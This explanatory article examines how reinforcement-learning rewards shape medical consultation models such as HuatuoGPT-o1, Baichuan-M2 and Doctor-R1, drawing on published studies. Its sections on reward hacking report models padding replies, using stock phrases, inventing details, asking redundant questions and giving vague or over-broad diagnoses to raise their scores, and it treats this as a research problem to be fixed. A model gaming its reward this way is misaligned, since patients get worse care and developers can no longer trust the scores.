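# Medical consultation models trained by reinforcement learning: what Baichuan-M2, HuatuoGPT-o1 and Doctor-R1 are rewarded for

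## How a language model is trained to conduct a consultation

A medical consultation model is a language model that questions a patient over several turns and then gives advice or a diagnosis. Since late 2024, several Chinese groups have trained such models, or close relatives of them, by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is called the reward, and developers have chosen very different things for it to measure. For HuatuoGPT-o1 (December 2024), the reward depends on whether the model answers an exam question correctly. For Baichuan-M2 (September 2025), it depends mostly on whether the reply meets a checklist that another model generates for each case. Doctor-R1 (October 2025) gets one reward for eight scored qualities of each turn and another for the final diagnosis.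 Baichuan, the company that makes M2, has since published M3 (February 2026) and M4 (June 2026).

### From exam question to consultation

In *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024) took their training questions from medical exams. One question describes a 51-year-old man with two months of worsening breathlessness and fatigue. It includes the findings from his heart and lung examination, ECG, chest X-ray and echocardiogram, and the model has to identify the most likely cause of his heart condition. The reference answer is chronic supraventricular tachycardia, a persistently fast heart rhythm. Reaching that answer takes medical reasoning, but the model doesn't have to question the patient or decide which tests matter, because the findings are already in the question.

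In a consultation the same man would say that he gets out of breath on the stairs. The rest comes out only if the doctor asks for it, and every answer changes which question is worth asking next. *Baichuan-M3* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 303 simulated consultations that lists, on average, 29 facts per case that the questioner should elicit. It marks about half of these as critical for the diagnosis or for excluding a danger. The doctor also has to judge when there are enough facts to stop. Stopping too early risks the wrong diagnosis, while going on too long tires the patient and, in an emergency, delays care.

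In *DOCTOR-R1*, Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025) treat the consultation as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of acting on incomplete information. The true state, everything wrong with the patient, is hidden. At turn $t$ the model has only an observation $o_t$, the conversation so far. It chooses an action $a_t$, its next utterance, and the patient's answer is added to the conversation to form $o_{t+1}$. In tests with simulated patients, diagnoses improved over more turns. Doctor-R1 reached the right diagnosis in 36% of cases after one turn and 58% after five, while GPT-4.1, a general OpenAI model, went from 33% to 54%.

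In *Baichuan-M2*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) also start from the gap between exams and practice. They write that models with high marks on the US medical licensing exam often do worse at practical clinical decisions, because the exam doesn't involve missing information, repeated rounds of questions or communication.

### Reinforcement learning, step by step

A language model writes a reply one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one), drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. Seen as a rule for choosing the next reply, the model is a policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable numbers, the parameters. Because the draws are random, the same message from a patient can lead to quite different replies. One round of training then goes like this:

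1. Give the policy a prompt, which may be an exam question or a conversation so far.
2. Sample one or more replies.
3. Score each reply. The score is the reward.
4. Change $\theta$ slightly, so that the tokens of replies that scored better than expected become more probable and those of the others less probable.

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates written examples, reinforcement learning never shows the model an ideal reply. Developers usually do some fine-tuning first, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that the model already produces occasionally. The *Baichuan-M2* team fine-tuned on two million examples, and the *HuatuoGPT-o1* team on 20,000 worked chains of reasoning.

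The words "better than expected" in step 4 matter because a reward of 0.6 is good on a hard case and poor on an easy one. The update therefore uses the advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline. The two algorithms behind most of these models differ mainly in where the baseline comes from.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Chen and colleagues used, trains a second network to predict the reward and takes that prediction as the baseline. It also limits how far one round can move the policy. Let $\rho$ be a token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and $A$ the advantage. PPO maximises

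$$\min\left[\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\right]$$

where the clip function holds $\rho$ between the two bounds. Chen and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.2. If the old policy chose a token with probability 0.10 and the advantage is positive, the objective stops rising once that probability reaches 0.12, however large the reward was. They also penalise the policy for drifting away from the model it was before reinforcement learning, measuring the drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two.

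Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops the second network. It samples a group of replies to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. Suppose a woman of 58 writes that she has had a burning feeling in her chest for a week. The policy samples four replies, and they receive the following invented rewards:

| Sampled reply | Reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asks whether the burning comes with effort and stops with rest | 0.9 | +0.4 |
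| Asks how long each episode lasts | 0.5 | 0 |
| Expresses sympathy and asks her to say more | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Tells her it is acid reflux and to take an antacid | 0.2 | −0.3 |

The group mean is 0.5. Training makes the first reply more likely and the last two less likely, and leaves the second alone. If all four had received the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from this patient. Training therefore doesn't favour a reply for any quality the reward doesn't measure, such as kindness.

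The usual version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example, that would turn +0.4 into about +1.6. In a group with rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49, the best reply would get about +1.4, so a difference of 0.01, which could easily be noise in the scoring, would affect the model almost as much as the difference of 0.4. *Baichuan-M2* subtracts the mean but leaves out the division, to reduce bias between tasks of different difficulty. It also removes the KL penalty because the penalty held back the growth of the reward. This makes sense if the reward is good, but it also removes a limit on how far a flawed reward can shift the model.

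Lai and colleagues print a different equation under the name GRPO. It compares the rewards of a preferred reply and rejected ones but omits the policy's probabilities, so training could not use it as printed to adjust the model. They ran their experiments in VeRL, an open-source library whose GRPO uses the group comparison described above, so Doctor-R1 was presumably trained that way. They also trained the same starting model with PPO, and the result scored 33.2 on HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark of health conversations, compared with 36.3 for GRPO.

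### Who scores the replies, and who plays the patient

The verifier is the program or model that checks an answer and produces the reward. In mathematics, a few lines of code are often enough. Medicine is harder even for exam answers, because one disease can have several names, so Chen and colleagues have GPT-4o decide whether an answer matches the reference. A reply to a worried patient has no single reference answer. People can judge such replies instead, and Zhongjing (2024), an earlier Chinese medical model, was tuned on human rankings of its replies. But reinforcement learning needs a great many scores. Doctor-R1 trained on 100,000 simulated dialogues of up to ten turns each.

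An automatic judge is a language model that grades another model's replies, often using a rubric, a checklist of weighted criteria. Judges can misapply negative criteria, which describe something a reply should not do. *Baichuan-M2* reports that when its judge was asked whether a reply conformed to such a criterion, it often rated the reply as good or bad instead of stating whether the fault was present. The team therefore wrote separate instructions for positive and negative criteria.

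Training on conversations also requires a simulated patient, a language model that plays a patient from a written case and should reveal facts only when the doctor asks. The same team found that small models did this poorly. They volunteered details, contradicted the case file, and either ended the conversation too soon or could not end it. Volunteering details is the most damaging fault, because a doctor who is given all the facts, as in an exam question, doesn't have to ask for them.

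An outcome reward scores only the final answer or diagnosis, while a process reward scores each turn. Suppose the model asks the woman with the burning chest nine questions, two of them pointless, and then gets the diagnosis right. An outcome reward credits all nine questions equally. *Baichuan-M3* identifies this credit-assignment problem as one of the main obstacles to training on long consultations. A process reward can single out the two pointless questions, but someone has to define a good question, and the reward then depends on a judge's opinion instead of a comparison with a known diagnosis.

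### Accuracy, experience and support

Suppose the model has asked the woman two questions and learnt that the burning comes on when she climbs stairs and fades when she stands still. The reference diagnosis in her case file is angina, which is pain from heart muscle that isn't getting enough blood. The file also records that she had a bleeding stomach ulcer last year, which the model has not asked about.

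The model could reply, "You have angina. Go to an emergency department now." The diagnosis is right and the advice is sound, since new chest pain on exertion needs urgent assessment. But the experience is bad for the patient, because she does not know what angina is, whether she is about to die, or whether she can drive herself there.

The model could instead thank the patient for describing her symptoms clearly, acknowledge that chest symptoms are frightening, explain in plain words that acid reflux is common and harmless, and suggest an antacid for two weeks. She might well prefer this reply, but it is wrong and could kill her.

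One of these two replies does better on diagnostic accuracy, which is how often the final diagnosis matches the reference, and the other does better on patient experience, such as whether the consultation was clear, respectful and reassuring. Real models can differ in the same way. On MAQuE, a 2025 benchmark with simulated patients, Lai and colleagues measured 67% accuracy and an empathy score of 47.8 out of 100 for OpenAI's GPT-5, compared with 60% and 93.8 for Doctor-R1.

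Suppose a reply names angina, explains it gently, sends her to hospital, and adds that she should start taking aspirin every day. Accuracy and experience are both fine, and aspirin is a standard treatment for people with angina. But it may be dangerous for somebody with a recent bleeding ulcer, and the model recommended it without finding out whether she had one. The advice is unsupported because the facts gathered from this patient do not yet justify it. *Baichuan-M3* calls the underlying habit "hallucination via assumption". Advice is also unsupported if medical evidence does not back it for anyone, for example if the model told her that vitamin E capsules would clear her arteries.

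A verifier can check the vitamin E claim against the literature without knowing anything about the woman, but to catch the aspirin failure, it has to read the conversation and detect that a question is missing. M3's fact-checker splits replies into claims that must be "verifiable even when detached from their original context". That works for the vitamin E claim but does little to catch a missing question.

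### When the reward goes up and the care does not

Every reward in this field is a proxy for good care, so a model can learn to score higher without giving better care, which researchers call reward hacking. The clearest account is in *Baichuan-M3*, which reports that under the style of rubric Baichuan used for M2, the model drifted towards padding, defensive stock phrases and invented details. The paper attributes this to writing rubrics from the patient's question alone. Such a rubric stays the same whatever the model replies, so the model can learn its patterns. The paper also describes models asking redundant questions in long consultations to cover more of the checklist. If a woman has chest pain on the stairs, a model that works through all 29 items before sending her to hospital endangers her by delaying her care, even if it scores very well for thoroughness.

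A model rewarded for shorter consultations can score better by skipping the medical history and finishing early. Yang, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *Baichuan-M4*, therefore count that reward only once the score for medical quality has passed a threshold.

### The models

The table gives each model's size in billions of parameters (B). Meta makes the Llama models, and Alibaba makes the Qwen models. M3's starting model is listed as it appears on Baichuan AI's download page, *Baichuan-M3-235B*. The M4 report gives neither a size nor a starting model.

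| Model | Maker | Date | Size | Starting model | Reinforcement learning on | Source of the reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, and Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data | Dec 2024 | 8B and 70B | Llama-3.1-Instruct | Single-turn exam questions | GPT-4o, comparing the answer with the reference |
| Baichuan-M2 | Baichuan | Sept 2025 | 32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Base | Single-turn tasks, then multi-turn conversations | Answer-checking rules, then an automatic judge with generated rubrics |
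| Doctor-R1 | Tsinghua University | Oct 2025 | 8B | Qwen3-8B | Multi-turn conversations | A second Qwen3-8B, judging each turn and the final diagnosis |
| Baichuan-M3 | Baichuan | Feb 2026 | 235B | Qwen3 | Multi-turn consultations in four stages, plus health advice | An automatic judge with rubrics, a check on each step, and a fact-checker that searches medical sources |
| Baichuan-M4 | Baichuan with a Tsinghua group | June 2026 | Not given | Not given | Multi-turn first visits, then follow-up visits | Rubric-based scores tied to key passages of the consultation |

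Strictly speaking, HuatuoGPT-o1 is a medical reasoning model. Its reinforcement learning includes no patients or conversations, so its behavior in a consultation carries over from training on other tasks.

Baichuan-M2's multi-turn training stage rewards individual replies. The team takes a segment of a conversation with a simulated patient, generates a rubric for that point, and grades the model's next reply against it. Lai and colleagues, comparing Doctor-R1 with its rivals, nonetheless list M2 as having an outcome reward and no process reward. The multi-turn stage has no reward for the consultation as a whole, and the team names training on complete sessions as future work. A model trained this way can learn to ask a good next question without being graded on where a series of questions leads.

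## HuatuoGPT-o1's reward for the correct exam answer

HuatuoGPT-o1 trained on exam questions and never on a conversation. It is therefore the comparison case for the consultation models, showing what a medical model gains when the reward depends only on the right answer. Chen and colleagues chose this reward because reinforcement learning had worked well in mathematics, where a program can check the final answer even if nobody checks the steps. In *Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs through Medical Verifiable Problems* (2025), they argue that the steps of medical reasoning are harder to check, but that exam questions are plentiful and have objective answers.

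### From 192,000 questions to 40,000

Chen and colleagues started with 192,000 multiple-choice questions from two collections, MedQA (US licensing exams) and MedMCQA (Indian medical entrance exams). With four options, a model that guesses is right a quarter of the time, and the reward would then strengthen whatever reasoning it wrote before the guess. They therefore wanted questions without options.

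The team discarded most of the original exam questions as unsuitable. It dropped those that three small models all answered correctly, along with very short questions, questions that required picking the incorrect option, and questions with several right answers. GPT-4o then removed any that looked too simple, had an arguable answer or made no sense without the answer options, and rewrote the rest as open questions, each with one short reference answer.

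About 40,000 questions remained, roughly one in five. The filter is sensible if a verifier has to mark each answer true or false. But it also removes cases with two plausible diagnoses or several acceptable treatments, and such cases are common in practice.

### The two training stages

Half of the 40,000 questions went into teaching the model to reason at length. GPT-4o wrote a chain of reasoning and an answer for each, and the verifier compared the answer with the reference. If it was wrong, GPT-4o had to continue with one of four strategies, picked at random:

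- **New path:** try an approach different from the earlier ones.
- **Backtracking:** return to an earlier point in the reasoning and continue from there.
- **Verification:** check the current reasoning and answer.
- **Correction:** criticise the current reasoning and repair it.

The search restarted after three unsuccessful rounds, and the team discarded the question after three failed searches. GPT-4o rewrote each successful search as a flowing monologue, with words like "hmm" and "wait", and added a reply in the style of GPT-4. Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned the Llama models on these texts.

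The second thoughts in the monologues are partly staged, because the prompts for all four strategies told GPT-4o that its conclusion was false and that its own check had to agree. A model that imitates these monologues learns to write "wait" and change course, but the examples don't show how to notice a mistake without being told.

The other half of the questions went into reinforcement learning with PPO. The policy writes its reasoning and its answer, and one outcome reward follows:

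$$r' = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the verifier accepts the answer} \\ 0.1 & \text{if the verifier rejects it} \\ 0 & \text{if the model answers without reasoning first} \end{cases}$$

A correct diagnosis with no reasoning before it therefore gets less than a wrong one with reasoning. Nothing checks whether the reasoning is any good. The full reward also includes the KL penalty:

$$r = r' - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \beta = 0.03$$

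Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model after fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues' equation adds the divergence term, which would reward the policy for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Their algorithm subtracts the term, and they presumably used that version in training.

The same group later turned a base model into a medical one, *HuatuoGPT-3-32B*, in a single stage of reinforcement learning, without separate fine-tuning.

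### What this reward would do in a consultation

Suppose the woman with the burning chest appeared as a training question with "angina" as the reference answer, and the model reasoned before each of these replies:

| Reply | $r'$ |
| --- | --- |
| Asks whether the burning comes on with effort | 0.1 |
| States that the cause is unclear without more information | 0.1 |
| Diagnoses acid reflux and recommends an antacid | 0.1 |
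| Diagnoses angina, explains it kindly and sends her to hospital | 1 |
| Diagnoses angina curtly and tells her to take aspirin every day | 1 |

The useful question gets the same reward as the mistake that could kill her. Let $p$ be the probability that the model's best guess is right. The expected reward for guessing is

$$p + 0.1(1-p) = 0.1 + 0.9p,$$

which is above 0.1 for any $p$ greater than zero. So guessing always beats asking, however thin the evidence. With one chance in five of being right, a guess has an expected reward of 0.28. If a sensible question earned 0.5 instead, guessing would be the better choice only when $p$ exceeded about 44%.

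Answering without asking for more information is fine on exam questions, because they supply all the facts and asking for more would be a way to avoid answering. It becomes a problem if the model does the same with a patient who has written only two sentences.

The last two rows get the same reward because the verifier's prompt contains the model's reply and the reference answer, but not the question. Without the question, the verifier can't take this patient's bleeding ulcer into account, so it can't penalize the aspirin. GPT-4o might occasionally reject a reply because of a glaring falsehood next to the right diagnosis, but its instructions are only to compare the reply with the reference. Tone doesn't affect the reward either. Any courtesy in the model's replies comes from the replies it imitated during fine-tuning, and the KL penalty helps preserve it.

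Chen and colleagues rule out clinical use of the model themselves, because it may still produce inaccurate or invented content.

### How often the verifier is right

The team checked GPT-4o's judgements by hand and found that 96.5% were right in the search stage and 94.5% in the reinforcement learning stage. They mention 200 samples but don't say how these were divided between the stages. There were presumably 200 from each, since 100 from each couldn't produce half-percentages. That would mean 11 mistakes in the reinforcement learning set, and with a sample of that size the true accuracy could be from about 90% to 97%.

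Exact matching looks for the reference answer's wording in the reply, so it misses synonyms, and it was right only 70.5% and 74.5% of the time. An 8B model that the team fine-tuned as a verifier exceeded 90%, so a good verifier for this task doesn't have to be large. The team has also published a 3B verifier under the name FreedomIntelligence.

The paper doesn't report whether the verifier's 11 mistakes were mostly wrong answers accepted or right answers rejected. The difference matters because random errors mainly slow training, while consistent leniency gives the policy something to exploit. Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, found two such exploits when they trained a model to list possible diagnoses for pathology cases. The model added rare diseases to every case, which increased the chance of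 a match, and it gave diagnoses so broad that the verifier accepted them for many different diseases. They added a penalty for both and gave the verifier a list of similar but wrong diagnoses. A diagnosis that also matched most of the wrong ones counted as too vague.

HuatuoGPT-o1's questions require one answer, which leaves less room for long lists. But its verifier prompt has no rule against vague answers, and nobody has reported checking for them.

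*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a related experiment that used rubrics instead of exam answers. During medical training, the reward from a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, rose sharply, while scores from a panel of reference judges rose much less. With a stronger verifier, the reward and the panel's scores stayed close, but the panel still rejected 15% to 21% of the criteria the verifier had newly credited.

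### What the model gained on exams

The table gives accuracy in percent. The first seven rows are for the 8B model. MMLU-Pro and GPQA are general benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues used their medical and biological parts.

| Test | Llama starting model | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedQA | 58.7 | 69.0 | 72.6 |
| MedMCQA | 56.0 | 57.9 | 60.4 |
| PubMedQA | 75.2 | 77.7 | 79.2 |
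| MMLU-Pro, health | 52.7 | 53.5 | 58.7 |
| MMLU-Pro, biology | 64.6 | 66.1 | 68.2 |
| GPQA, genetics | 33.8 | 41.2 | 48.8 |
| GPQA, molecular biology | 46.8 | 53.5 | 59.7 |
| **8B average** | 55.4 | 59.8 | 63.9 |
| **70B average** | 70.3 | 71.0 | 73.4 |

Reinforcement learning added 4.1 points to the 8B model's average and 2.4 to the 70B model's. This was most of the 70B model's total gain, since fine-tuning had added only 0.7. The 8B average somewhat overstates the benefit of reinforcement learning because the largest gains came on GPQA, which has so few relevant questions that the team averaged five runs. On the three standard medical tests, the gain was between 1.5 and 3.6 points. *Disentangling Reasoning and Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025) supports the MedQA result, listing 71.2% for the 8B model.

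Two of the team's other experiments support their case for checkable answers combined with long reasoning. Fine-tuning on the original multiple-choice questions and their correct options left the average roughly where it started, so the answers alone taught the model very little. And reinforcement learning helped more when the model had first learnt to reason at length. The gain was 1.1 points for models that answered directly, 2.6 with short reasoning and 3.6 with long reasoning, which averaged 712 tokens. (These figures group the tests into five, which is why the last one is 3.6 and not 4.1.)

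### Later evidence on rewarding only the answer

Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, studied the harder case of training without an answer key. The model answers each question many times, and the most common answer counts as correct. On multiple-choice medical questions this hardly improved accuracy, although the model's answers became much more alike. To find out why, they trained the same model on competition mathematics problems in two formats. It improved steadily with free-form answers, but with four options it improved at first and then collapsed. Different wrong arguments kept leading to the same wrong option, which then became the most common answer and earned the reward.

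HuatuoGPT-o1's reward is based on an answer key, so a wrong answer earns no extra reward for being popular. The collapse therefore doesn't show that this reward is broken. If anything, the experiment supports the decision to remove the answer options.

Fan and colleagues then replaced the vote with a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning, and used the lowest step score as the reward. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy across four datasets from 63.5% to 74.0%, compared with 66.5% for HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, which started from the same model. The comparison favours their model because it was trained on the test questions, though without the answers. When they used the average step score instead of the lowest, the reward rose almost to its maximum while accuracy fell below its level before this training.

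Their comparison of HuatuoGPT-o1's 8B model with its starting model is more worrying. The 8B model scored 3 to 6 points higher on the three exam datasets, but on DDXPlus, which uses synthetic patients rather than exam questions, it scored 66.0% against the starting model's 69.5%. One dataset is limited evidence, but Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, similarly concluded from a survey and a new benchmark of clinical tasks that medical training raises exam scores but the gains don't carry over.

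HuatuoGPT-o1 does much worse when information is missing. In *CLExEval*, Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026) removed the most telling clues step by step from 40 rare cases, and two physicians and two senior medical interns scored the replies. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B was right on 77.5% of the full cases and 22.5% of the barest versions. GPT-4o-mini fell further, from 95.0% to 32.5%, so the drop can't be attributed to HuatuoGPT-o1's reward. Some of the barest cases may also be impossible for anybody to diagnose, in which case the best reply would be a question. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) turned exam cases into consultations and found that accuracy fell sharply across fifteen models, even though the facts were still available on request.

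Ajmal M. and colleagues also examined the reasoning behind HuatuoGPT-o1's 100 wrong diagnoses. In 44 of them, the right diagnosis appeared in the reasoning, but the model gave a different final answer. An outcome reward penalises that answer but can't credit the model for considering the right disease.

A rising score doesn't show that a model's answers depend on its written reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained on 40 non-medical tasks with outcome rewards and cut the model's reasoning short at different points to see whether its answer changed. On 19 of the tasks, the answer came to depend less on the reasoning. Fine-tuning first on a few good examples largely fixed this. HuatuoGPT-o1 was also fine-tuned first, so it may be less affected, but nobody has run this test on it.

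If the reasoning matters, one option is to reward it directly. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FaithMed*, trained small models to search medical sources before answering exam questions. An automatic judge scored each step, for example on whether the model had looked for relevant evidence and applied it to the patient described. The table shows average accuracy in percent over seven benchmarks:

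| Training | 1.7B model | 4B model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search, no reinforcement learning | 38.6 | 52.5 |
| Outcome reward only | 41.0 | 56.5 |
| Outcome reward plus one process score for the whole answer | 41.5 | 56.8 |
| Outcome reward plus a score for each step | 47.8 | 61.2 |

The outcome reward alone helped, as it did for HuatuoGPT-o1. Scoring the reasoning as a whole added almost nothing, but scoring each step separately improved the results further.

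Fan and colleagues, Yu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues all trained their models on questions that already included the facts needed to answer them. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, come closest to testing an outcome reward on a model that has to ask for the facts. Their model requests findings one at a time from a simulator and then commits to an action, such as emergency treatment. The reward is the value of that action minus 0.03 for each question. Training on this reward often raised the average score but also taught the model to commit too early, sometimes after a single question. In one abdominal emergency, it acted after one finding, although the best possible strategy gathers four. Adding a reward for questions that reduced uncertainty gave better results across three training runs.

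The cases are artificial, and only two of the 60 test cases in the diagnostic task were high-risk, so the findings about emergencies are tentative. The penalty for each question also encourages the model to stop early. HuatuoGPT-o1's reward has no such penalty, but it is harsher in another way, because a reply that asks a question is marked as a wrong answer and the model never receives the patient's response.

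## Baichuan-M2's reward from generated checklists and simulated patients

Unlike HuatuoGPT-o1, Baichuan-M2 can earn a high reward for asking a good question. If the generated rubric for the woman with the burning chest includes "asks whether the burning comes on with effort", a reply that asks this earns the points immediately. Flaws in the simulated patient, the rubric or the judge make the reward less reliable.

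### The simulated patient

M2's patient simulator builds on earlier work at the same company. In *Exploring the Inquiry-Diagnosis Relationship with Advanced Patient Simulators*, Liu, Tu and colleagues (2025) wanted to imitate patients in online consultations, who worry, ask questions and may disengage if the doctor repeats a question. They used GPT-4o to label the moves that doctors and patients made in real consultations, such as expressing concern or asking about side effects. They then selected good sequences of moves, combined them with medical records to generate 1,000 new dialogues, and fine-tuned a 72B Qwen model on most of those dialogues.

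The resulting patient contradicted its record in 0.31% of turns, compared with 3.71% for a GPT-4 patient that was given only a prompt. GPT-4o rated the resulting patient 0.87 out of 1 for human-likeness and the GPT-4 patient 0.31. The resulting patient failed to address the doctor's question more often, in 4.79% of turns compared with 0.93%, but real patients do this too.

Each simulated patient for M2 has a script with a medical half and a psychological half. The medical half comes from a de-identified record and includes the main complaint, the history of the present illness and past illnesses. The psychological half uses the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), which sorts people into 16 personality types. Extroverts ask about treatments, while introverts accept what the doctor tells them. "Feeling" types react more strongly to the doctor's manner than "thinking" types do, which affects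 whether they follow the advice. Social background also matters, so a patient who is short of money often resists expensive options. The MBTI is needed here mainly to make the patients differ from one another, although psychologists have long criticised it as a description of real people.

A large model could play these roles well but cost too much to run throughout training. To make a small model reliable enough, the team divided the work between three units:

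- The termination gate decides whether the conversation is over, using preset triggers such as the doctor giving a diagnosis.
- The affective unit writes the patient's reply in character.
- The fact unit checks the reply against the script for contradictions and for details that the doctor has not asked about.

If the model asks the woman what brings on the burning, the affective unit, playing an anxious extrovert, might answer that it happens on the stairs and ask whether it could be the ulcer that bled last year. The fact unit should hold back the ulcer, which is in her file but hasn't been asked about. A real patient might well mention it, but the simulator withholds it, at some loss of realism, so that the model has to learn to ask.

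The team found a trade-off between playing a person convincingly and staying true to the record. They scored simulators on how well the patient kept to its personality and background, how well it kept to the medical facts, and how often it avoided disclosing personal information irrelevant to the consultation. Adding the psychological half of the script to DeepSeek-V3, a large general model, raised the first score but significantly lowered the other two. With the team's own smaller simulator, the first score rose and the other two stayed stable. DeepSeek-V3 was the only comparison, and the team doesn't say who or what assigned the scores.

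*Baichuan-M3* reports that the patient simulator became unstable when it played proactive patients, and M3's training uses passive ones instead.

A patient's personality is only part of what makes a history hard to take. According to *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), the traits in earlier simulators mostly affect how patients communicate or remember, whereas real patients often describe their symptoms vaguely and leave out important details until someone asks. The traits the M2 team describes concern manner, money and attitudes to treatment. None of them would produce a patient who can only say that her chest "feels funny". A doctor would need to ask her different questions than a patient who reports burning in the chest when climbing stairs.

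### Writing the rubrics

The team first had a language model write the rubrics directly. These were too uniform and sometimes missed the main point of a case, so the team brought in doctors:

1. Medical experts set the dimensions to assess, such as diagnostic accuracy.
2. A language model proposes many criteria within those dimensions.
3. Baichuan's clinical experts choose the criteria that suit the case.
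4. They give each criterion a whole-number weight from −10 to 10, with negative weights for things a reply should not do.
5. Language models expand these examples into a larger collection.

The team then trained a rubric generator on this collection, mixed with mathematics, programming and instruction-following data. Larger models wrote better rubrics but required too much compute to run during training. *Baichuan-M2* describes all the criteria as "rigorously validated by experienced clinicians". That can only apply to the examples the doctors worked on, because the generator writes new criteria during training.

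Communication and empathy are one dimension among several, and Baichuan has not published their share of the weight. The list of dimensions also varies. The instructions for weighting give five as examples, including communication and empathy, while the account of the rubric stage lists seven. Baichuan's download page for M2 mentions eight dimensions but names only medical accuracy, response completeness and follow-up awareness. The same three come first in a list of eight abilities that the team assessed with its synthetic prompts. Empathy is not on that list, so it may have carried no weight for some of the training prompts.

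### What the 92.7% agreement measures

The team tested the generator on 100 cases spread evenly across the prompt categories. Doctors chose the most suitable criteria for each case from a list of candidates, the generator wrote its own, and GPT-4.1 compared the two sets. The team reports 92.7% consistency.

This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because two criteria counted as consistent if they belonged to the same dimension. For the woman with chest pain, the doctors might choose "asks about bleeding before recommending aspirin", while the generator writes "suggests an antacid". These could count as a match because both concern treatment, even though the generator's criterion rewards the reply that could kill her.

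With so few dimensions, many matches would occur by chance. An easy check would be to compare the doctors' criteria for one case with the generator's criteria for a different case. If that also gave about 90%, the original result would mean very little. The team reports no such baseline and doesn't say whether the generator had already trained on the 100 cases.

The test also ignores the weights, so a generator that gave a polite greeting +10 and the right diagnosis +2 would have scored just as well. The team doesn't report how often the judge's verdicts on actual replies agree with those of doctors. The 92.7% is decent evidence that the generator covers the right topics, but the reward also depends on the content of each criterion, its weight and the judge's verdict.

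### From checklist to reward

The judge receives the conversation and one criterion at a time. It writes a short explanation and returns true or false, so a reply can't earn half the points for a criterion. *Baichuan-M2* states only that the total is scaled to between 0 and 1. *Baichuan-M3*, whose rubric system follows M2's, gives a formula:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i a_i \;-\; \sum_{i:\,w_i<0} w_i}{\sum_i |w_i|}$$

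Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $a_i$ is 1 if the reply meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Subtracting the negative weights ensures that the worst possible reply gets 0 and the best gets 1.

Suppose a man has been coughing for ten days and is afraid he has pneumonia, but everything he reports points to a viral infection that will pass. An invented rubric might have four criteria:

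- names the likely cause (+10)
- asks which medicines he takes (+5)
- acknowledges his worry (+3)
- recommends a needless antibiotic (−8)

The absolute weights add up to 26. A perfect reply meets the three positive criteria and avoids the negative one, so it scores $(18+8)/26 = 1$. The last column of the table uses HealthBench's own rule, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes it. That rule divides the points earned by the sum of the positive weights only and raises any negative result to 0.

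| Reply | M3 formula | HealthBench rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Leaves out the acknowledgement | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Perfect, but adds the antibiotic | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Misses the cause, otherwise perfect | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Meets no criterion at all | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Only recommends the antibiotic | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A useless reply gets 0.31 under Baichuan's formula because it doesn't recommend the antibiotic. This is harmless in training, because GRPO subtracts the group's average, so only differences between replies matter. Baichuan's formula is better suited to training in one respect. HealthBench's rule gives the last two replies the same score, so a model trained on it could not learn that saying nothing useful is better than recommending the wrong drug.

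Acknowledging the man's worry is worth 3/26, or about 0.12. Because the judge marks each criterion only true or false, a stock phrase such as "I understand this must be worrying" may score as much as an explanation of why pneumonia is unlikely. Once every sampled reply contains the phrase, the criterion no longer affects any advantage, so it stops training the model to get better at reassurance.

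A false claim lowers the score only if a criterion covers it. The perfect reply would still get 1.00 if it also told the man that honey kills the virus. A general criterion against arbitrary assertions might catch this, but the judge would have to detect the error without medical sources, since its instructions include none. M3 adds a separate fact-checker for such claims.

The aspirin failure is different because a rubric could include "recommends aspirin without asking about bleeding" at −8, and the judge could check this by reading the conversation. So rubrics can penalise advice that the facts gathered from a patient don't yet justify, if the generator produces the right criterion.

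### Three stages of reinforcement learning

The first stage resembles HuatuoGPT-o1's training. The team collected problems in mathematics, programming, instruction-following and medicine, and kept those that had a single definite answer, needed reasoning and were suitably difficult for the fine-tuned model. A strong model's answer also had to match the reference. The team then used rules to check the answers. It saw clear gains on complex diagnosis and treatment planning and smaller ones on questions of medical knowledge, while results in competition mathematics held steady.

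Rubrics replace the answer key in the second stage. The prompts are open-ended medical requests, such as to explain a treatment plan, analyse a case or advise on follow-up. The model writes a reply, and the judge grades it against the generated rubric.

The third stage adds the simulated patient, and the generator writes a new rubric after each exchange. The cases vary by specialty, by the patient's age, sex and other illnesses, and by how common the disease is.

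### Replies that "cover everything"

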